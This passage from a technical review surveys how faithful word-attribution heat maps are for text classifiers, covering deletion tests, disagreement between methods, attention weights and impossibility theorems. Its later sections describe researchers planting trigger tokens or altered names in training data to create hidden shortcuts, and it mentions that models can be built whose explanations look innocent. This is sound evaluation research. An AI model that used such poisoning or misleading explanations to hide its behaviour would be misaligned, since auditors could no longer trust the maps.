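Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, changed the classifier instead of the test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half of the documents were intact and the other half had a random share of their tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Because this training prepares the classifier for texts with any number of masked words, developers can run the deletion test directly on the classifier they deploy.

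The results show that the damage problem also occurs in text. When every token was masked, an ordinary RoBERTa was less accurate than always guessing the most common label. With the new training, it matched the accuracy of that guess. The new training caused no loss of accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets, though it needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. In a statistical test on the network's internal values, the masked texts were generally not unusual inputs for the new classifier.

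Madsen and colleagues then compared nine ways of scoring words on the same 0-to-100 scale, but without retraining. Methods that mask words were the most faithful, although they had done poorly in the tests by Atanasova and colleagues. On single sentences from film reviews, masking one word at a time scored 171, integrated gradients 106 and the plain gradient 40. Scores can exceed 100 because some methods distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Removing only the supporting words can push the classifier to the opposite label, so it does worse than it would with no information. When the researchers ignored the distinction between supporting and opposing evidence, masking scored 55 and integrated gradients 45. On an artificial question-answering task, these versions of the two methods scored 96 and 98, effectively a tie.

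Masking methods lead partly because they score words with the same operation that the test uses to check the scores. The method with the highest score on the film sentences, 187, searches for the masking order that does best on the test. The result is still useful, because an organisation that fine-tunes its own classifier could add masking to the training, use one-word masking for its maps and measure how well the maps work, without losing accuracy. It could not do this with a commercial language model, and Madsen and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to models that generate text.

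### What counts as a high score

A comprehensiveness score of 0.25 means little by itself. Edin and colleagues show why with two weighted sums of four inputs. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both give 1.0 when all four inputs are present. Removing the inputs one at a time, largest weight first, gives average drops of 0.75 and 0.90. The exact explanation is known and used in both cases, but the second gets a better score because its model relies on fewer inputs.

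The way a model combines its inputs also changes the limit. If either of two words is enough for a label, as with "superb" and "excellent", even a perfect map scores low, because the first deletion has no effect. If both words are necessary, the first deletion removes the whole effect. On short customer reviews, the highest score any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and around 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 is excellent for the first and poor for the second.

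Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the best and worst that any ranking could achieve for that classifier and document:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both weighted sums now get 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, a search program keeps a handful of the most promising orders at each step. The search took about a minute for a 100-word text with BERT and ten minutes for a 512-token text. News-topic classifiers needed a search 200 times as wide, for reasons that are still unclear.

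Edin and colleagues applied this normalisation to twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods. It often changed which classifier appeared to have the most faithful maps, but mostly preserved the ranking of methods for a single classifier. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and as low as 0.25 for classifiers. A developer choosing a method for one classifier can therefore use the raw scores, but they don't support claims that one classifier is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared classifiers this way.

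Normalised scores also show how much methods could still improve. On longer customer reviews, the best method reached 0.75 of the possible range for a BERT classifier and only 0.44 for a RoBERTa one. These scores don't correct for the damage that deleting words does to a text, because the classifiers had ordinary training. The deletion order that lowers confidence most may do so partly by producing stranger texts.

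### Holding constant how much text is kept

Some newer tests for large language models use the scores themselves, not just their order. They keep each token with a probability equal to its score, so a token with a score of 0.9 is kept 90% of the time, and then measure how much the model's output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, published in January 2026, identifies a flaw in this design. If a method gives many tokens high scores, the test keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original whether or not the scores are good.

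The proposed correction raises every score in a map to the same power, chosen so that the average score equals a target. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.34 without changing their ranking. The researchers compare all methods at the same average, repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% of the text, and combine the results into one number.

The correction changes the ranking of the methods. The table shows sufficiency for film reviews with the open model Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is better, unlike in ERASER. Value Zeroing blanks out one token's internal representation at a time. DeepLIFT is the relative of layer-wise relevance propagation mentioned earlier. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention.

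| Method | Words kept before correction | Score before (rank) | Score after (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.590 (3) |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.551 (8) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (3) | 0.585 (4) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.574 (5) |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.568 (7) |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 (6) | 0.570 (6) |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 (7) | 0.603 (1) |
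| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8) | 0.592 (2) |

Random scores had ranked second only because they kept the most text, and the corrected test puts them last. The two methods that had kept the least text move from the bottom to the top. Any earlier ranking based on the uncorrected test is therefore unreliable. But the corrected test doesn't produce a clear winner. Across five datasets and two models, no method dominated on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead with Mistral-7B was only 0.520 to 0.517. On single sentences from film reviews, random scores had the best comprehensiveness of all nine methods tested with Mistral-7B.

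Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Heat maps usually highlight much less than that, so this result only weakly supports showing analysts a few coloured words from a language model. The researchers can't tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models simply need more context. Results were better for the fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, where masking the top tenth or fifth of the tokens usually did the most harm. A developer who moves from such a classifier to a prompted language model should therefore test the maps again.

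## Disagreement between methods and what can be proved

Deletion tests rarely identify a single best attribution method, so a developer usually has several defensible ones to choose from, and these often colour the same text differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most used "disagree" to mean that the methods ranked different inputs at the top, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. Only one thought raw scores from different methods were comparable.

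### How much the maps differ

Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement on an LSTM that sorts news items into four topics with 91% accuracy. They ran six methods on 7,600 items and compared the 11 words each method scored highest, which is a quarter of the average item. Two of the more similar methods, the plain gradient and gradient × input, shared 61% of these words, compared with 25% for random picks. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. This measure is strict, since swapping the first two words counts as two mismatches. Random rankings would score about 2%.

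The disagreement is worse for transformers. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) used Kendall's τ to compare the methods' full rankings of the words. τ is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP in the table are two fast approximations of Shapley values.

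| Methods compared | DistilBERT, film reviews | DistilBERT, single sentences | LSTM, film reviews | LSTM, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.550 | 0.499 | 0.941 | 0.971 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.105 | 0.286 | 0.654 | 0.497 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.109 | 0.042 | 0.702 | 0.806 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.182 | 0.051 | 0.219 | 0.109 |

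For DistilBERT on film reviews, LIME and integrated gradients put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected for unrelated rankings. The most worrying result in the table is the τ of 0.042 between the two SHAP versions. Both estimate the same quantity, so at least one must estimate it poorly. A developer who installs "SHAP" for a transformer could get either version.

Kendall's τ probably exaggerates the disagreement a reader would notice, because it gives the order of "the" and "of" as much weight as the order of the top two words. Neely and colleagues show a sentence about a film where the average τ is only 0.01, yet nearly all the maps highlight "technically". On a sentence pair with a τ of 0.05, the maps highlight visibly different words.

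Methods disagree partly because they pick different words in the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, ran six methods on a DistilBERT model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. In 1,951 short phrases such as "the ships" where the plain gradient picked the noun, gradient × input picked "the" 899 times. The average pair of methods shared 22% of the words that either one picked. Counting a phrase as shared when both methods picked any word in it raised this to 38%. However, a map and a randomly shuffled copy of itself also shared 28% to 38% of phrases, so chance explains much of the increase. LIME and SHAP shared 64% of phrases, which is clearly above that level. The difference between "the" and "ships" is harmless to an analyst, and a tool that coloured whole phrases would hide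 it.

The rest of the disagreement comes from what the methods measure. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how a method fills in missing inputs and how it handles inputs that act together. Both choices came up in the earlier examples, where a background of ordinary messages changed the score of "urgent" and the methods split the joint effect of "not bad" differently. Disagreement doesn't mean either method is broken, but an analyst who sees both maps without knowing about these choices will still be confused.

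### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people settle such conflicts. They showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7%. In a third of the reasons they gave, participants cited the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said that one explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. In nearly a quarter, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

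Fourteen participants had encountered disagreement between methods in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The sample is small, but these participants had technical training and access to the model. Most analysts have neither, so they will see whichever map a developer preferred.

The map that most methods agree on may not be the most faithful one. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that agreement between different methods is a sign of faithfulness, but a test in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored 116 internal features of GPT-2, a small language model, for their influence on sentiment, then changed each feature to measure its real effect. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient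 × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and they did not reliably predict the direction. The comparison is a little unfair to the methods, because they explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". It also concerned internal features, not words. Still, methods that share an assumption can share its errors, so agreement among three gradient-based maps should not be counted as three independent pieces of evidence.

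The same doubt applies to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more. Staff would see fewer conflicting maps, but the developer would still have to test whether the maps were faithful.

### The dispute over attention weights

An earlier argument about disagreement centred on attention weights. In an attention step, a network takes a weighted average of the tokens' internal representations, with weights that add to one. Colouring each word by its weight needs no extra computation, and many people took the result to show which words mattered.

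Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, gave two reasons to reject attention weights as explanations. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores, and very different weights could produce the same prediction. To see how the second can happen, suppose a simplified classifier's score is a weighted average of word values, and "superb" and "excellent" both have the value 2. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The first map highlights "superb" and the second highlights "excellent", but an analyst can't use the prediction to choose between them because it is the same for both.

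Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. If it has to be the only possible account of a prediction, the alternative weights are a serious problem. If it only has to describe how this network reached its answer, the fact that another set of weights would have given the same answer matters much less. They also objected to treating the weights as separate from the rest of the model, and proposed four tests:

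- Give every token equal weight. If accuracy doesn't fall, attention contributes little to the task and its map has little to explain.
- Train the model from several random starts to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the learned weights and use them in a simpler model, to see whether they contain useful information about the words.
- Train a whole new model to make the same predictions with weights as different as possible.

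Some models with different attention weights made similar predictions, but a simpler model performed poorly when given those weights. The original weights therefore contained information about the task that the substitutes lacked. This weakens the argument that attention can't explain a prediction because other weights could produce it too, though it doesn't prove that the word with the largest weight is the most important.

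The argument from correlation has held up less well. The table above shows that attention agrees poorly with integrated gradients, but on DistilBERT, LIME often does no better. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods, because none of them has been established as a standard.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, avoided this problem by studying only tasks on which attention correlated well with other measures of importance. They tested whether attention maps improved people's trust in a model and reliance on it, and concluded that the maps were unsuitable for this purpose even under these favourable conditions. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) takes a milder view, advising extreme care in reading attention patterns but accepting that they can help diagnose a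 model that focuses on the wrong part of its input. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

The deletion results described earlier support neither side in general, because attention maps did well for some models and tasks and poorly for others. For now, it is sensible to treat attention as one more attribution method, without assuming that it shows what the model used any better than the others do.

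### Training the same classifier twice

Even a developer who uses only one method can get different maps after retraining. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers with the same data, design, settings and pretrained transformer. The classifiers in each pair differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top. They gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts.

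For texts with the same label, the researchers took the top quarter of the words from each copy's map and divided the number of words in both lists by the number in either list. They then compared the first copy with an "untrained" one, made by resetting its top layers to random values. The table gives averages over four datasets and four transformers. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

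| Method | Overlap between two trained copies | Overlap between a trained and an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Random lists would overlap by about 14%, so the maps of two trained copies have a lot in common. But at an overlap of 56%, more than a quarter of the words highlighted for one copy are not highlighted for the other. For integrated gradients, the overlap ranged from 35% for RoBERTa on financial headlines to 82% for DistilBERT on film reviews.

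Two copies of BERT can classify a sentence the same way but produce different gradient maps. Both classified a film-review sentence praising "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. One copy's map highlighted "substance", "rather", "coloring" and "movie", while the other's highlighted "heart", "suspense" and the two pieces of "deftly". The two maps had only "at" and "yarn" in common. On another sentence, the two copies had the same top five words.

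Zafar and colleagues treat the two copies as equivalent and count the different maps as a failure of the methods. Their evidence does not establish this, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every label and still react differently when a word is missing. In that case, the different maps accurately describe different models. Either way, a moderator who learns from the maps what a filter reacts to may have to learn it again after the next update, even if the labels barely change.

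The comparison with untrained copies is more troubling for the gradient methods. A map that looks the same before and after training can't show much of what the classifier learned from its labelled examples. Some of the overlap is to be expected, because resetting the top layers left the transformer underneath intact, including anything it had learned during training. SHAP distinguished trained from untrained copies far better than the other methods did.

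Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the untrained copies. For BERT on film sentences, they had to delete 49% of the words in random order to change the untrained copy's label, but only 26% in SHAP's order. They count this as another failure, although a faithful method should also describe an untrained network accurately. Still, the result shows that a good deletion score is not evidence that the map reflects anything learned from the data.

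The same instability appears outside text. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models of different types that made the same predictions on 20 datasets, such as census records. In 77% of the pairs, the two models differed in at least one of their three most important inputs. Running SHAP ten times on the same model gave identical scores, so the differences came from the models.

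In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that some of this disagreement is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. No ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same between training runs and put every pair of inputs in order. The theorem is about rankings for a whole model, not maps of single documents. Suppose "verify" and "account" nearly always occur together in phishing emails. After some training runs the model will rely more on "verify", and after others on "account", although all the models label emails equally well. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs, and one that stays the same will be wrong about some of the models unless it ranks the two words as tied.

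They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which makes reversals rare and gives interchangeable inputs tied scores. This suits a developer who wants to know what the data supports, but it helps an analyst less because the organisation deploys only one model, which may rely heavily on the word "verify".

### What a complete and linear score cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about a single trained model. The result covers every method that is both complete (the scores add up to the difference from the reference) and linear (a sum of models gets the sum of their scores). SHAP and integrated gradients are the best-known examples. The theorem concerns the common use of these scores to infer how the output would change if an input changed slightly.

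A model with one input t is enough to see the problem. Let t = 0 be the reference and t = 1 the actual input, and compare

f(t) = t and f(t) = 4t − 3t².

Both functions equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But the slope at the input is +1 for the first function and 4 − 6 = −2 for the second. Reducing t to 0.9 lowers the first output to 0.90 and raises the second to 1.17. A user who reads the positive score as "more of this input means a higher output" would therefore be wrong about the second function.

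Any other slope is possible too. For any number c, the function (1 + c)t − ct² gets a score of 1 and has a slope of 1 − c at the input. Conversely, functions that behave identically near the input can have any score. Take a function that equals t from 0.9 upwards and, below that, follows a straight line to some value v at the reference. Its slope at the input is always +1, but its score is 1 − v. With v = 1 the score is zero, although the output clearly responds to the input.

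The score depends on the model's behavior at the reference, which in a flexible model can differ from its behavior near the document. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, a linear method scores each function as if it were alone, so the one-input examples apply to each function in a model with many inputs.

The theorem itself is about telling two behaviours apart, for example whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Suppose a user has some rule for deciding this from the scores. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right about a "rising" model and sensitivity its chance of being right about a "falling" one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

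specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Guessing totals 1, whether by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always answering "rising" (1 + 0). No rule that uses only the heat-map score is guaranteed to do better, because for every pair of behaviours there are two models, one showing each behaviour, with the same score, and the rule must treat them alike.

### The theorem's conditions and its reach for text

The proof needs two conditions. First, the input can vary over a range around its actual value, and the reference lies at least partly outside that range. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with a function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet the second condition. The scores do give the right answer for a weighted sum of word counts, which is too simple to meet it.

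Text only partly meets the first condition. The numbers in a token's embedding can vary continuously, but a word is either in the document or not. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word's presence has only two. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover what happens when a word is removed, which is the question that matters most to a moderator.

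A similar failure does occur with whole words, however. Compare the invented "not bad" classifier with a simpler one that reacts only to "not":

| Text | Original classifier | Simpler classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | +2 |
| bad | −3 | 0 |
| not bad | +2 | +2 |

The Shapley values are 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad" with both classifiers, and integrated gradients gives the same scores if the simpler classifier is f(a, b) = 2a. The heat maps are therefore identical, although deleting "bad" reverses the original classifier's label and has no effect on the simpler one's. Deletion scores do differ, because they are 5 for "not" and 3 for "bad" with the original classifier, and 2 and 0 with the simpler one.

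Later papers often misreport the theorem. Caraker and colleagues describe it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties. The theorem does not rule out using the scores to divide up a prediction. In the one-input example, 1 is the correct total for both functions, but it is a mistake to use that total to predict the effect of a small change.

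Defenders can also object that the theorem describes the worst case. It shows that misleading models exist among all the networks a developer could train, not that training usually produces them. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly complain that single counterexamples are little evidence of whether a method is useful. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two answers, one of which uses a family of very simple functions, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve. This family is too limited for the theorem to apply, but under mild conditions the sign of a complete and linear score still gave the wrong direction for more than a quarter of the functions.

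They also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, to see whether the scores showed which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were no better than guessing on images. These experiments are good evidence that the problem affects ordinary trained networks. They didn't include text, so how often the problem misleads people about text classifiers is still an open question.

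### Ways around the result

One option is to restrict the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers all the functions the model might be that give the same output for one case. It defines an explanation as informative if keeping only the functions that would also get the same explanation leaves a less complex set. Complexity here measures how well the functions in a set could fit random labels.

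By this standard, a user learns nothing about a model from gradients if it could be any smooth function, or from SHAP if it could be a decision tree of any size. Gradients become informative if the user knows that the model's output changes slowly and without sharp bends, and SHAP does if the user knows that the tree is shallow. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region of similar inputs, not just one. Günther and colleagues consider current explanations meaningless for audits and regulation unless they come with such assurances.

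Their standard is demanding. An explanation might show that an email's phishing probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 without the word "verify". This would probably fail the standard, because a huge variety of functions would still fit, but it might be all that an analyst handling that email needs. The strictness is easier to justify for an auditor who has to rely on the developer's own explanations, since people can build models whose explanations look innocent.

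The other way out is to ask the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user who wants to know whether an output is sensitive to an input can try n random changes to it and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the changes cover a range of width δ and the output can't change faster than L times the input, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with probability

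1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of tries needed rises steeply when inputs have to change together. For ten inputs at once, the paper estimates that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 tries.

Testing whole words takes less computation, because a word can be absent in only one way. A tool could let a moderator strike out a word and see the new label after running the classifier once. But the moderator has to think of the right word to strike out, and is unlikely to try a footer that looks like part of every company email.

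## Whether heat maps reveal a classifier's hidden flaws

A heat map would be most useful if it drew attention to a cue, such as an email footer, before anyone suspected the cue was a problem. This is hard to check on an ordinary classifier because nobody has a list of its flaws, so researchers train classifiers with a flaw they have chosen.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for text:

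1. Choose a cue that never occurs in the data, such as the made-up token "#0", and a rule that links it to a label.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the cue, and give each copy the label that the rule requires, whatever its content.
3. Train one classifier on the original data plus these copies, and another on the original data alone.
4. Run both on new texts that all contain the cue. The first should get nearly all of them right, and the second should do no better than guessing.
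5. Compute heat maps for the first classifier and count how often the cue comes out on top.

In their experiments, the first kind of classifier got at least 99.7% of the planted texts right and the second kind got 50%. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so the first kind must be using the cue. The planted test therefore has a known answer for the cue, but it can't check the scores of the other words. Deletion tests have no known answer, because they infer a word's importance from the classifier's reaction to a damaged text. Accuracy on the original test data fell by at most 0.6 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the flaw.

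Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label, and in the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. Real shortcuts can also depend on more than one token. For example, "3" indicates a film reviewer's verdict only as part of "3 out of 10". The researchers also scattered some of the special tokens through ordinary training texts, without changing the labels, so that the tokens wouldn't stand out merely because they were unusual.

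The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for long film reviews. For the two-token shortcuts, a score of 0.50 can mean the method usually found one token and missed the other.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
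| Gradient, average | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word reference | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The best method depends on the network. The plain gradient with the L2 norm, one of the simplest methods, works best for BERT. For the LSTM, it misses about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, and integrated gradients or LIME does better. A method that finds easy shortcuts may also miss harder ones. In the LSTM, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut but only 35% of the tokens when context mattered.

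Settings that few users would think to check mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its norm lowered BERT's single-token score from 0.99 to 0.41. On short film sentences, changing only the reference for integrated gradients raised BERT's ordered-pair score from 0.14 to 0.71. Bastings and colleagues also show a real sentence in which "eastwood" got the highest score from one method and the lowest from two others. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with good reviews would not know which map to believe. The researchers' results all come from a single training run, so the small differences may not be reliable, but the large ones probably are.

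### Rarer and more natural shortcuts

The planted texts made up a sixth of the training data and always followed their rule. Real shortcuts are usually rarer and less consistent. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created a more realistic shortcut by changing actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in favourable reviews and another only in unfavourable ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews.

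Changing 0.3% of the training reviews cut accuracy on favourable reviews from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "bad" actor, and on unfavourable ones from 70% to 33% with the "good" actor. Even when each name appeared in only about 25 reviews, a fifth of which contradicted the pattern, accuracy fell by 4 points.

To test the maps, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the score of the planted name with the scores of random names in the same reviews. LIME separated them better than integrated gradients did, and a new method separated them further still. The new method identifies attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) whose output directly favours one label, then traces that output back to the words. It needed one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off the heads it identified also reduced the average accuracy loss from 30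 points to 6.

This is good evidence that attribution scores can contain traces of a rare shortcut, but the software was given the name's position and something to compare it with. An analyst would have to notice the name among the other coloured words, and an actor's name doesn't look out of place in a film review.

Natural shortcuts are probably harder to find than planted ones. The pooled heat maps of Ebert and colleagues put all 227 texts with a planted two-token shortcut into one cluster, but grouped only half of the film reviews containing ratings. In most of the other reviews with ratings, at most one of the five highest-scoring tokens was a digit.

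### Flaws that someone already suspects

Heat maps are more reliable when the user knows which words to check. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied hate-speech classifiers that might react to words for race, gender or religion. They measured the bias of each prediction by swapping the group named in the comment and recording how much the probability changed. They then checked whether the group word's attribution score predicted this change.

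The better methods did predict how far a prediction would move after the swap. One-word deletion worked best for BERT, and gradient methods with the L2 norm worked best for Qwen3-4B, a prompted language model. On 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions about comments mentioning race, the half with the highest gradient scores on the group words moved by an average of 5.02 percentage points after the swap, while the other half moved by only 0.09. Asking a language model to judge the same predictions worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 as biased, but these were less biased than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, which moved by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for those it didn't flag.

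The scores did not reliably identify the fairest of several classifiers. Wang and colleagues ranked differently trained or prompted versions of a model by the average score of the group words. No method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the words in a validation set and measuring the change. They suggest that training a model to be less biased also alters its attribution scores, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. A moderation team therefore shouldn't conclude that a new filter is fairer just because its heat maps highlight "Muslim" or "black" less strongly.

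Developers can also watch a suspected cue during training. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small transformers for five epochs (passes through the training data) and computed gradient × input maps after each epoch. In one experiment, 80% of the training texts began with a token that matched the label. The token's share of the total attribution peaked around the third epoch, while accuracy on clean texts stayed fairly high. The highest accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than without the planted token, but a developer could easily miss that drop without a clean run for comparison.

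Dhayalkar also proposes using the epoch at which the maps stop changing much as a warning signal, which doesn't require knowing the cue. This was epoch 3 in every run, with or without the shortcut, but the definition makes that result almost inevitable. Five epochs give four measurements of change, and the signal is the first epoch where the average of two consecutive measurements is no higher than the median of all four. If the changes shrink steadily, the median equals the average of the second and third measurements, so the signal is always epoch 3. Stable maps also show only that the evidence the classifier uses has stopped changing much, and that evidence may be a shortcut.

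### Flaws that nobody suspects

The best-known test of whether heat maps reveal unsuspected flaws used only images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They trained some classifiers that relied on the added feature and sound ones that did not.

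When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, four gradient-based methods highlighted it. All of the methods did poorly on the blur. They also produced false alarms. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 against a map of the tag alone for the flawed dog classifier and 0.76 for the sound one. A user who saw the tag highlighted could have rejected a classifier that didn't rely on it.

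Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
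|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

They conclude that no method worked for people who had no warning. The figures are slightly more favorable to heat maps, since people who saw them rated the flawed classifier lower than the sound one. But a 3 is a neutral answer, and a developer who gets one will probably release the classifier. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores, which measure the effect of features that the user names in advance, tended to reject the flawed classifier. An earlier study of defective models, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), similarly found that people relied mainly on the predictions to spot a defect, even when they had attribution maps.

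The conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown flaws, and proposes a way to measure how well different types of explanation do this. But even if an explanation contains a trace of the flaw, someone still has to notice it.

No text experiment discussed here repeats the comparison between people with and without a warning. The closest is *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), in which practitioners searched film reviews for artefacts that the researchers had inserted. People who saw only influential training examples mostly gave up early, because they had to work out what a long review had in common with the one in front of them. Highlighted words at least narrow the search. But these participants knew there was something to find, whereas an analyst working through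 a queue of emails does not.

An analyst may also never open a document that triggers the flaw. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, created a natural-looking shortcut by removing every negative sentence that contained "movie" from a set of film sentences. A BERT classifier trained on the rest got only 47.5% of the test sentences with "movie" right. Those sentences made up less than 3.3% of the data, so a person would need to look at about 90 random maps for a 95% chance of seeing one. Idahl and colleagues criticize most earlier studies for showing people only examples with the flaw, which makes explanations look more useful than they are.

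One remedy is to have software choose which cases people inspect. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on classifiers of images with accompanying text, built on the language model Gemma-3-4B. Their program measures how much the image, the text and the combination of the two contributed to each prediction, flags predictions with an unusual pattern, and searches for small edits that change the label, so nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. When a planted marker appeared in 6% of chest X-ray cases, the program ranked every case that relied on it as more unusual than every ordinary one. But Hasić and colleagues warn that a common shortcut may look normal. The program could therefore miss a footer that appeared in most of the phishing examples, and it is better suited to finding rare flaws than widespread ones.

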